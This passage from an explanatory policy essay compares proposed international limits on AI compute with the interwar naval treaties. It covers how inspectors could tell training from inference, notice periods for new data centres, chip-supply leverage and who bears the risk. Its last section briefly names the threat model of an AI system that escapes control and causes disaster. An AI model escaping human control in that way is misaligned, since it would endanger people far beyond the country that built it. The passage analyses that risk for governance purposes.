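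Outsiders would find it harder to see what the chips were being used for, because the same hardware can train a new model or answer questions with an old one. An AI developer could admit to owning a data centre but lie about its use, just as Germany hid the true draught of the *Scharnhorst*.

Inspectors have some ways to tell training from running a finished model. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips, so they could require slower cables. They could also rerun part of a declared job and compare the results. Controls built into the chips would need less intrusive inspections, but Scher and colleagues think a version strong enough to resist tampering by a government is probably two to five years away. A separate deal without inspectors, like the 1935 agreement, would leave the leader dependent on its intelligence services, and other countries would know only what the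 leader chose to tell them.

### How fast a newcomer can catch up

Developers can build a data centre far more quickly than Germany could build a battleship. Finke cites build times of about four months for the fastest frontier facility so far and twelve months for the fastest planned one-gigawatt site. He therefore sets his notice period at four months, compared with the two years' notice the Washington treaty required.

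The three-month wait in the 1936 naval treaty was a small part of the time needed to build a battleship, but a newcomer to frontier AI could finish most of a data centre in that time. Political institutions are not getting faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts them with AI models, which in four years went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

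Besides time to construct a building, a newcomer needs chips to put in it. A country can buy them quickly if the seller agrees, but making them requires factories, specialised machines and years of practice. Most newcomers are therefore more like India before its nuclear bargain than Germany in 1935. They cannot credibly threaten to build without limit if talks fail, so a supplier has less reason to accept a deadline like Ribbentrop's. China is the main exception because it has its own chip factories. Smuggled chips, stolen weights and open-weight models would also help a newcomer catch up without a supplier's consent.

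Chip sales are also easier to reverse than the recognition Britain gave Germany. A supplier cannot easily recover chips it has delivered, but chips are typically useful for only a few years. The supplier therefore keeps some influence over a buyer that needs replacements. Machines for making chips last longer and could end the buyer's dependence on its supplier, so the MIRI draft requires both the United States and China to agree to every sale of such machines, even between parties.

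### Who bears the risk

How well the naval comparison holds depends on which danger the limit addresses. It holds well if countries mainly fear the military or economic power that AI gives a rival. The leader can protect itself by keeping a wide enough margin, while a generous deal with the newcomer harms countries closer to its size or within its reach, as the 1935 agreement harmed France and the Baltic states.

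If the main danger is an accident or a system that escapes control, the leader's margin gives very little protection, because a newcomer with 35 percent of the leader's compute may still have enough to cause the disaster. Finke assumes that the important risks threaten all of humanity, and Scher and colleagues treat even one superintelligence built by a non-party as comparable to a nuclear war. On that view, an absolute limit would make more sense than a ratio, and it would have to cover the leader too.

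Misuse falls between these cases. A cyberattack or an engineered disease could start in one country and do most of its damage in another that had no say in how the first obtained its models or chips. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would help if the victim were American or Chinese, but nothing either government has announced requires it to warn other countries.
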